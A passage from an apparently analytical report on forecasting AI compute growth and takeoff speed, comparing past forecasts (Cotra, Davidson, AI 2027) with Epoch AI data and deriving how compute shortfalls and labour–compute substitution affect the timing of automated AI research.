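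AI forecasters worry that growth in chip output will slow, for example from 2.5× to 1.9× a year. A model that includes output could capture that slowdown, unlike a time trend. But the historical data contain few such cases. Nagy and colleagues remark that annual production of the technologies they studied rarely fell much, so their results are weak evidence about what happens when an input stalls.

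### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of a plain trend should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a good year moves the whole later path. The variance of the forecast error is then

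error variance ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the standard deviation of those changes, in natural logarithms. The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend from only m changes. Any error in the trend repeats every year, so the variance it adds grows with the square of τ.

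If K is 0.2, a typical year is about 20% above or below trend. With ten years of data and a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5. The standard deviation is 0.2 × √7.5 = 0.55, and e^0.55 is about 1.7. The outcome has roughly a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast and a 95% chance of being within a factor of 3.

When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, squared forecast errors were about twice as large as it implied. Unusually fast or slow progress in one year tended to continue into the next. A version of the model that allows for this persistence matched the errors well, and it raises the factor in the example from 1.7 to 2.0.

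K also differs between technologies, from 0.05 for cars to 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. Technologies that improve faster are more erratic. A straight line fitted to Farmer and Lafond's data gives a K of about 0.32 for a technology that improves 49% a year, the recent rate for AI chips' performance per dollar. The table uses ten years of past data throughout.

| Years ahead | K = 0.2, independent shocks | K = 0.2, persistent shocks | K = 0.32, persistent shocks |
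|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 3 | 1.5× | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| 5 | 1.7× | 2.0× | 3.1× |
| 10 | 2.4× | 3.3× | 6.7× |

If chip output grows 1.93× a year, it will increase 14-fold from 2026 to 2030. If output were as erratic as the last column assumes, the typical error after four years would be a factor of about 2.6, and the increase would have a two-thirds chance of falling between 5-fold and 37-fold. The range based on factory plans, 1.6× to 2.2× a year, gives an increase of 7-fold to 23-fold. This is probably too narrow, although factory plans contain information that past data lack, and Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which may behave differently from output.

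Short histories make forecast errors larger. Epoch AI's 2.5× rate for quarterly chip sales starts in 2024, so it rests on about two yearly changes. At K = 0.32, even with independent shocks, a four-year forecast from two changes has a typical error of 3.0×, compared with 2.0× from sixteen changes. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept shrinking as they used more history, up to sixteen changes, the most they could test on a good number of technologies. More history helps only if the older data describe the same process, and the AI chip market before 2023 was arguably different.

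Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead also tended to be too optimistic, though few of the data series were long enough to test this. Experts did not reliably forecast better than extrapolated trends. Farmer and Lafond cite US forecasts of nuclear power costs, which were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

### Cotra and Davidson

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) was the most influential early attempt to use compute to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra estimated how many operations training such an AI would take, mostly by comparison with the brain, and then how soon a developer could afford them, based on spending, the price of compute and software efficiency. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) kept similar inputs but added AI's own contribution to research.

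*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data for the years since. Both came close on how much developers would spend and how fast compute would get cheaper, which is a good result for 2020, when the largest training runs cost a few million dollars. But they left out the length of training runs, which also grew.

The largest error was in software efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve about 30% a year and which has roughly tripled every year. Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that by 2019 a model needed 44 times fewer operations to match the image-recognition score of AlexNet, a 2012 model. That is an improvement of about 1.7× a year. Cotra lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow tasks with clear scores. Later research suggested that a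 larger effect runs the other way, because old tasks have little room left for improvement while the frontier has plenty. Cotra had also warned that this part of the model had received the least work.

Training compute has grown about 3.6× a year and software efficiency 3.0×, so effective compute has grown 10.7× a year. The forecast for effective compute was 3.6× a year according to Astral Codex Ten, but about 2.5× under the original settings of Davidson's online model. Dividing each by the forecast software growth of 1.3× leaves 2.8× or 1.9× for compute itself. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 58% to 77% of the underestimate, and compute for the rest.

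Even the compute part of the forecast was substantially wrong. A 2020 forecast of 2.8× growth a year is almost fourfold too low after five years, and one of 1.9× is more than twentyfold too low. Some of the shortfall comes from leaving out run length, which amounts to forecasting that it will never change. A trend fitted to total training compute would have included it automatically.

But the best-known trend of the time would have given a far worse forecast. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. Extending that trend from 2020 to 2025 would have overestimated training compute by more than 300-fold. Epoch AI's trend of 4.1× a year, which goes back to 2010, is much closer to the 3.6× a year that followed, but nobody had published it in 2020. A forecaster who projected the inputs separately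 would have had reason to doubt OpenAI's trend, because 11.5× annual growth soon requires more money than any company has.

The uncertainty in Cotra's model was also too small. Astral Codex Ten reports that it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that one reason was the model's use of single numbers, instead of ranges, for the rates of change in chip prices and software.

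### AI 2027's compute forecast

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, which multiplies growth in chip efficiency by growth in chip production, predicted a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. Between 12 and 16 million of those were in operation, depending on whether chips take one or two quarters to install.

Dean's figure is therefore 10% too low compared with chips sold and 12–50% too high compared with chips in use. Chips sold is the closer match because Dean adds up each year's production with little allowance for delay, although the text calls the stock "available", which suggests chips in use.

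That good result came from two errors that partly offset each other. Dean started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and forecast 2.1× growth over 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, which implies a starting stock of about 6.7 million.

| | Dean | Epoch AI | Dean ÷ Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million | 1.27 |
| Growth in 2025 | 2.1× | 3× | 0.71 |
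| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 0.90 |

Dean's starting level was 27% too high, which offset most of the error from a growth rate that was 29% too low. The error in the starting level seems to go back to 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI estimates that new compute grew 2.7× in 2025, which implies that chipmakers added about 13 million H100e that year and 5 million in 2024. Dean also estimated 5 million for 2024, but put the stock at the end of 2023 at 4 million, while Epoch AI's figures imply it was below 2 million. The two may count older chips differently.

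The growth error probably came from Dean's allowance for harder manufacturing, which cut the expected growth of packaging and memory from 2× to 1.65× a year. TSMC's average packaging capacity roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, assuming it grew evenly through each year. Without the allowance, Dean's 2× combined with 1.35× for efficiency would have given 2.7×, which matches the actual growth.

The errors also offset each other for OpenAI, which Dean assumed would lead. Dean put the company at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI puts it at 386,000. At Dean's growth rate of 3.4× a year, OpenAI would have had 1.6 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.7 million.

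Dean forecast how much each company that owns chips would have by adding its expected 2025 purchases to what it already had. These forecasts were less accurate than the forecast of the total.

| Chips at the end of 2025 | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million | about 5 million |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

The xAI forecast, which was more than double the outcome, started from the company's announcement of about $30 billion in spending. Such announcements are weak evidence of when the chips will be running. In a world total, one company's delay frees chips for others, so the errors partly cancel. They don't cancel in a forecast of how much compute the leading developer will have, which is the number takeoff models use.

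In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo similarly judged that compute growth was mostly on pace with the forecast, except possibly for the largest training run. Their best guess was that no company had yet trained a model with much more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but they were very unsure because companies no longer disclose such figures.

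Compute kept up with the scenario better than most other things Lifland and Kokotajlo graded. Progress on all the quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace when each category counted equally. Counting each prediction equally raised the average to 75% and the median to 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own organisation's work, but Epoch AI's figures support their finding on the world's stock of compute.

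Results for 2026 will be a harder test of Dean's forecast. If chipmakers sell 2.5 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, the stock will reach about 53 million H100e by the end of the year, a third more than Dean's 40 million. The forecast's high starting level would then no longer make up for its low growth rate. As with the chip roadmaps, the forecast total has so far been more accurate than the explanation behind it. Dean's account of the supply chain was wrong about leading-edge wafers, which became scarce more than a year earlier than forecast.

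### A comparison with plain trends

Extending the 2024 trend in Dean's own table would have forecast 2025 about as well as Dean did, with no knowledge of packaging or memory. The stock grew from 4 million to 8.5 million H100e in 2024, and repeating that growth rate gives 18 million at the end of 2025, the same as Dean's figure. Annual production grew from 2 million to 5 million in the same year, and repeating that growth rate gives a stock of 21 million, slightly closer to the 20 million sold.

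So far, there is little evidence that detailed models forecast compute either more or less accurately than simple trends. Forecasts that modeled inputs separately were much more accurate than the popular trend in 2020 but no more accurate in 2025. Across dozens of other technologies, modeling inputs separately gave a slight advantage, and only to forecasters who knew the future value of the input.

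There are very few past forecasts to judge from. Cotra's and Davidson's are not fully independent, because Davidson reused much of Cotra's method. *AI 2027* was only nine months old at the end of 2025. The outcomes are also estimates, and whether Dean's forecast was too high or too low depends on whether one counts chips sold or chips in operation. Edelman and Ho's prediction that lead times would slow compute growth has had only a year to come true, and spending has sped up since.

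All the AI forecasts also cover years in which compute kept growing fast. A model with separate inputs should be most useful when one of them stops growing, and clock speed is the only clear example here. Anyone who had modelled heat carefully in 2001 could have predicted that clock speeds would stall below 5 GHz. But predicting that computing itself would stall would have been wrong, because parallel chips provided another way to use the transistors.

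## How much faster does AI research go with more compute?

A forecast of chip output four years ahead could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.6, judging by how erratic other fast-improving technologies have been. The effect of such an error on a takeoff forecast depends on the elasticity of research effort to compute (ε), the percentage by which research effort falls when a developer has 1% less experiment compute.

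Under the law of software progress, a lasting 2.6× shortfall in both training and experiment compute eventually lowers software efficiency by a factor of 2.6^(ε/β), in addition to the direct loss of training compute. If β is 1, effective compute ends up 2.6 times too low when ε is 0, 4.2 times too low when ε is 0.5, and 6.8 times too low when ε is 1.

Once AI does the research, forecasters also need to know whether extra labour can make up for missing compute, because the number of AI researchers can grow much faster than the stock of chips. Assumptions about how research responds to its inputs affect the forecast dates of earlier milestones too. The AI Futures Project put full coding automation about three to five years later in its December 2025 model than in its earlier one, in large part because it now expected partial automation to speed up research less.

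### Labour, compute and substitution

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

R = [α K^ρ + (1 − α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. It converts to the elasticity of substitution, σ, by

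σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a developer that minimises its costs will use about 2% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use about 0.5% more. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α). *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed this case for deep-learning research and noted that the assumption matters because compute grows faster than the number of scientists.

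The table shows what happens when labour becomes abundant and compute stays fixed. Both inputs equal 1 today and have equal weight. The last column is ε after labour has grown a thousandfold, calculated with the same formula, ε = αK^ρ / (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ).

| σ | ρ | Research effort with 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Unlimited labour | ε at 1,000× labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
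| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× | 1.00 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× | 0.94 |
| 0.87 | −0.155 | 2.9× | 13× | 43× | 88× | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | no limit | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3× | 266× | 250,000× | no limit | 0.03 |

If σ is below 1, compute sets a limit on research effort, however much labour is added. As labour grows, ε approaches 1, and a developer with half the compute does close to half as much research. If σ is above 1, ε falls towards 0, so an error in the forecast of experiment compute hardly matters once AI labour is plentiful.

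Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They add an exponent λ, at most 1, for the diminishing returns to doing research in parallel. If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, it is (1 − α)λ > β, which is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then cause an explosion, which they think is fairly implausible.

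These conditions describe the long run. With σ at 0.87, research effort could still rise many times over before limited compute stopped its growth, so a takeoff could be fast for a while and then slow down.

### Estimates from what AI companies buy

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so it should be possible to infer how easily one replaces the other from how much companies raised their compute per employee. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, compute prices from GPU rental rates, and training compute from Epoch AI.

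When Whitfill and Wu measured K as raw compute, they found σ = 2.58, which means compute and labour replace each other easily. Experiments may have to get larger to stay useful as the best models grow, so they also tried measuring K as the number of experiments near the scale of the largest training run. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

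In a simplified example, the same history can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using 100 times as much per researcher. The response is the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose the largest training run also grows 100-fold, so a near-frontier experiment needs 100 times as much compute. Each researcher still runs the same number of near-frontier experiments, but each experiment costs 10 times as much relative to a researcher's pay. Companies do not run fewer experiments per researcher when the relative cost rises, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

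Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

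They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the raw-compute estimate is not that stable. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Another reason to doubt the estimate is that taking the size of training runs into account changed it completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The near-frontier estimate has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so it is constant in their data by assumption. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The figure of a third is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training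 runs. A constant ratio other than a third would not bias the estimates, but a ratio that changed over the decade would bias both.

A σ near zero is also hard to reconcile with the past ten years. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If the number of those experiments had been a hard limit, software progress should have slowed, but it has stayed roughly steady at about 3× a year. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this objection. It is stronger evidence against a σ near zero than against one of, say, 0.8.

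### Estimates from asking researchers

The AI Futures Model uses a median ρ of about −0.155, or σ ≈ 0.87, so labour and compute are slight complements. The model raises compute to the power 0.65 and coding labour to the power 0.5 before combining them in the CES function, because each has its own diminishing returns. When coding labour is abundant, research effort is proportional to K^0.65, so ε is 0.65. A tenfold cut in experiment compute would then reduce research effort by a factor of 4.5.

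In this model, the CES function combines only coding labour and experiments. Research taste multiplies the result, so doubling taste doubles research effort even if compute is fixed. A takeoff can therefore speed up on existing chips even though σ is below 1.

The estimate of how research speed responds to compute comes from a poll of AI researchers. The model also needs an estimate of how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour, and the 90% interval for that estimate runs from 2 to 201 times today's pace. With equal weights, the ends of that interval correspond to σ of 0.5 and 0.88. Polls of this kind are small, and a related one about research taste had twelve respondents.

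In an earlier round of interviews for *AI 2027*, researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). That implies a lower ε of 0.22.

### Estimates from spending

Estimating the elasticity from spending gives a much higher number. If a company minimises its costs, the elasticity of research effort to an input equals that input's share of research spending. This is because a company that got more from its last dollar of compute than from its last dollar of salaries would move money from salaries to compute until the returns were equal. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research budgets, and use an ε of 0.67.

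The interviews and the spending share are hard to reconcile. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research and labour is a perfect substitute for it, a tenfold cut in compute would remove 60% of the research, more than the 40% that researchers expected. If labour is a worse substitute, the loss would be larger. Research may have strong diminishing returns, so that losing 60% of the effort reduces progress by less than 60%, or the researchers may have underestimated how much they depend on compute. Companies may also spend more on compute than would minimise their research costs, for example because good researchers are scarce.

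The same dispute affects estimates of whether software progress can sustain itself. Forethought summarises this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress on fixed chips accelerates if r is above 1. Its median estimate starts from Epoch AI's data on image recognition and then adjusts for several effects:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Software doublings per doubling of researchers, image recognition | 1.4 |
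| Better software also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get to work at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns decline as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The two hardware steps together cut r by more than half. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) similarly lowered their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

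Forethought lowers r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for experiment compute. Given its assumptions that σ is 1 and that labour and compute have equal weight, this is right if the compute input had been growing a third as fast as the number of researchers. That is defensible if what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has hardly grown. Ho and Whitfill use raw compute, which at OpenAI grew about 1.5 times as fast as staff on a logarithmic scale. With that ratio, Forethought's calculation lowers r from 4 to 1.6, and the remaining steps take it to about 0.6. Ho and Whitfill themselves divide r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1.

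Measuring research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run has opposite effects in the two analyses. In Whitfill and Wu's data, it makes labour a poor substitute for compute and a software-only takeoff unlikely. In Forethought's calculation, it implies that past progress owed little to growing compute, so holding compute fixed would slow progress less.

### What 2026 has added

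No one published a clearly better estimate of σ in the first nine months of 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field in September, called the existing estimates of σ inconclusive and used spending shares instead. It had no data for one of the shares it needed, what companies spend on running AI researchers.

A rough calibration tests whether AI already improves itself fast enough for progress to accelerate without more compute or more people. It measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress would accelerate on its own if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when there was little sign that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since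 reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures engineers' productivity, and labour is only part of research. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6×, which is 3% per point. Research gains less than engineers do because it also depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to keep rising, so the threshold could still be reached.

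Changes in how the companies use their own chips may provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Although that share started out tiny, a shift this large is a much stronger test of how well AI labour replaces other inputs than the price changes Whitfill and Wu studied.

### Extrapolating to extreme ratios

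Most measurements of σ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. A takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. Forethought calls such extrapolation "truly heroic", and the CES formula shows why. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if σ is 1 and 46% if σ is 2. With a million times more labour, research effort is multiplied by 2, 1,000 and 250,000 respectively.

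Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to measure ε, but to estimate σ precisely, managers would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 46% gain in a situation they have never seen. An experiment that gave some teams a tenth as much compute as others would be more informative. Ho and Whitfill propose allocating compute budgets to researchers at random, but doubt that many organisations could afford the most important version, which would test ideas at the scale of the largest models.

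Estimates from manufacturing look worse for a fast takeoff, with σ around 0.7 and a ceiling of about 6× today's pace. Forethought gives several reasons why AI research should be less limited:

- Factory data record more workers, and say nothing about smarter or faster ones.
- A more efficient algorithm also makes each experiment cheaper, so fixed chips can run more experiments.
- Researchers can change what they work on when compute is scarce. They can run smaller experiments, stop failing ones sooner, or improve the tools and prompts around a finished model.

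The last reason is the most important because it means σ depends on how long researchers have to adapt. Economists tend to find higher values of σ over long periods than short ones. One explanation is that companies at first use extra workers badly, then invent methods that suit the new mix. Human organisations take years to do this, while fast AI researchers might take weeks. Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which gives a ceiling of at least 32× with equal weights. Eth and Davidson also give an example of learning from small experiments, in which OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

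However, small experiments may miss the most valuable ideas. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and check. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of pretraining, the main phase of training, has improved 2.5× a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5× at small scale, which is less than half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Switching to small experiments therefore seems possible, but with slower progress. This fits a σ a little below 1 better than either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

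Besides compute, the difficulty of dividing up the work and recombining the results may hold back even millions of automated researchers, according to a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. The AI Futures Model makes a simple allowance for this by applying an exponent of 0.5 to coding labour, so a hundredfold increase in coders counts as tenfold.

### A tenfold cut in compute

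In 2026, an analyst used a modified AI Futures Model to estimate how much a developer's progress would slow if it lost 90% of its compute for experiments, AI researchers and training, and its compute then stayed at that level. The median estimate was that it would progress from one capability milestone to the next about 6 times slower than a developer that kept its chips, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

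The modification was necessary because both ways of putting such a cut into the usual formula, E = C × S, give wrong answers. In the takeoff models, C is the total training compute a developer has accumulated.

This version overestimates the slowdown because dividing C by ten makes capability drop tenfold immediately. In reality, the developer keeps its best model and can go on improving it and using it for research.

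Leaving C alone and only slowing its growth understates the slowdown instead. Capability then grows at about the rate of software progress, and because software provides much of today's growth, the cut seems to slow progress by half or less. Including the lost experiments raises the slowdown to about 10^ε, or 4.5× when ε is 0.65. This is still too low because the formula applies every new algorithm to all the compute the developer has ever used, including training that finished years before anyone discovered the algorithm.

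The modified model counts training compute as a flow, T, in operations per year, and multiplies each operation by the software efficiency at the time the developer uses it:

E′ = T × S

E′ is the rate at which effective compute grows. Suppose a developer has accumulated 100 units of effective compute and then doubles its training efficiency. The usual formula immediately raises its total to 200 units. Under the flow formula, the total stays at 100, but each new operation counts double. After a year, the developer reaches 300 units if it can train with 100 units of raw compute a year, or 120 if a cut has left it with 10.

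The size of the slowdown follows in a few steps. The proportional growth rate of E is T × S / E. With T constant, this rate rises when S grows faster than E and falls when S grows more slowly, so it settles at s, the growth rate of S. From then on

T × S = s × E

Now compare the two developers at the same level of capability, E. Use the subscript 1 for the developer with all its chips and 2 for the one with a tenth of them. Then T × S₁ = s₁ × E and (T/10) × S₂ = s₂ × E. Dividing one equation by the other and writing N for the slowdown, s₁/s₂, gives

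S₂ / S₁ = 10 / N

The developer with fewer chips reaches a given capability later, and needs better software to make up for having less compute. If N is 6, its software is about 1.7 times as efficient as the other developer's.

That better software also makes the next improvement harder to find. The law of software progress says that s = R / S^β, and the cut lowers R by a factor of 10^ε, so

N = 10^ε × (S₂ / S₁)^β = 10^ε × (10 / N)^β

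Collecting the terms in N gives N^(1+β) = 10^(ε+β), and therefore

N = 10^((ε + β) / (1 + β))

The results are as expected at both extremes of β. If β is very large, software hardly improves however much effort goes into it, so progress depends on training compute alone and the slowdown is the full 10×. If β is close to 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and N equals 10^ε, the factor by which research effort falls.

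The table gives the slowdown between the extremes for four values of ε. These are implied by the *AI 2027* interviews (0.22), a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights (0.5), the AI Futures Model with abundant coding labour (0.65), and a case in which research speed depends almost entirely on compute (0.9).

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.22 | 2.4× | 3.0× | 4.1× | 5.5× |
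| ε = 0.5 | 4.0× | 4.6× | 5.6× | 6.8× |
| ε = 0.65 | 5.2× | 5.8× | 6.7× | 7.6× |
| ε = 0.9 | 8.3× | 8.6× | 8.9× | 9.3× |

The two middle rows cover 4.0× to 7.6×, close to the simulation's 80% interval. The formula treats ε as constant over a tenfold change. This is roughly true in the AI Futures Model during takeoff, when experiments are the main limit on research, but less accurate earlier, when human labour still matters. For a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the simulated median is about 5×.

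The formula also leaves out the transition after the cut. At first, capability grows ten times more slowly, because training has slowed tenfold and the software is no better than before. The rate then recovers towards the steady value. A real developer might do even worse, because the model treats training as one continuous run, whereas some new designs require training from scratch, which takes much longer with few chips.

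If compute falls short by a factor of k, takeoff takes k^((ε + β) / (1 + β)) times as long. With ε at 0.65 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 0.77, so a developer with 2.6 times less compute than forecast would take about 2.1 times as long to get from one milestone to the next. Across the table, the same shortfall makes takeoff between 1.4 and 2.5 times as long.

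## How far does the date of automated research move?

Slower compute growth also delays the start of takeoff. The length of the delay depends on how far away the milestone is, how much compute growth slows, and whether software progress slows with it.

### An illustration

Suppose automated research needs 4 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. If raw compute grows 4× a year, it adds 0.60 OOM a year. If software efficiency adds another 0.50 OOM a year, developers reach that level in 4 / 1.10 = 3.6 years.

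Now suppose a forecaster models the inputs separately and concludes that compute can grow only 2.2× a year, the top of the range that chip factories could probably support until 2030. Compute then adds 0.34 OOM a year. If software progress continues as before, reaching the milestone takes 4.8 years. If software progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, it adds 0.28 OOM a year and reaching the milestone takes 6.4 years.

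Slower compute growth alone therefore delays the milestone by 1.1 years, and assuming that software slows too delays it by another 1.6. The table gives the years to the milestone and adds an intermediate case where compute growth accounts for two-thirds of software progress.

| Compute growth a year | Software unaffected | Two-thirds of software progress comes from compute growth | Software slows in proportion |
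|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3× | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 2.2× | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 1.7× | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.5 |

The last column is a little too pessimistic because software progress would not slow at once. Research effort depends on how many chips a developer has, and that number doesn't fall when its growth slows. If β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1, the law of software progress gives 6.0 years instead of 6.4.

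The date of the slowdown matters more. If compute keeps growing 4× a year for two more years and then drops to 2.2× a year, the milestone arrives in 4.1 to 4.9 years, depending on how software progress responds. A milestone 2 OOMs away would arrive before the slowdown began.

### When software progress depends only on compute

The right-hand column is close to an argument that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out in full in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their milestones are time horizons at 50% or 80% reliability. They start from two trends between 2019 and 2025, a time horizon that doubled about every seven months and exponential growth in OpenAI's R&D compute for training and experiments.

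They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, C × S. They also assume that software efficiency S follows the usual law of software progress, with experiment compute K as the only research input:

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × K^λ

The exponent λ allows for diminishing returns to running more experiments. Dividing by S gives a growth rate proportional to K^λ / S^β. That rate can stay constant only if S^β grows as fast as K^λ, so in the long run S grows λ/β times as fast as K. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

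growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. If γ is constant, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. When compute growth halves, the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14.

This law leaves out researchers, both human and AI. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, and that their forecast would hold only until one began. They justify the omission on the grounds that compute may be the main bottleneck. Estimates of how well labour replaces compute are too uncertain to settle whether it is.

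They do test what happens if human researchers also matter. Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates and staff growth of 1.6× a year at OpenAI, they find that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, whereas Ho and Whitfill give that weight to compute. Switching the weight from labour to compute only changes the slowdown from about 42% to 46%. Neither calculation includes AI researchers, whose numbers could grow far faster than 1.6× a year.

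### The Llama and Qwen test

The proportionality also requires γ to be constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ in training compute but use the same methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

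If γ is constant, each family's points should lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for every family. One shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within families, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The lines flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained Llama 3.1 models of every size on the same data. The largest had too little data for its size, so some of its compute was wasted. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used a published formula to replace each model's compute with the least that could have reached the same training loss, which raised the R² to 0.949. The estimated γ is about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

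This supports half of the argument, that more compute lengthens the time horizon at a steady rate when methods stay the same. Because the methods don't change, it can't show whether new methods depend only on compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and some flattening remains. A curve that allows for flattening fits better, with an R² of 0.972, and makes the delays much longer.

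The same framework puts software progress at about 3.5× a year, close to earlier estimates. The 95% interval runs from 1.9× to 37×, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

### Delays on OpenAI's compute path

Whitfill and colleagues based their compute forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They extended the 2029–30 growth rate beyond 2030 and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so their forecast already splits compute into spending and compute per dollar. They did not check whether factories could make the chips or whether there would be power to run them. In their forecast, compute grows at its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

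| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
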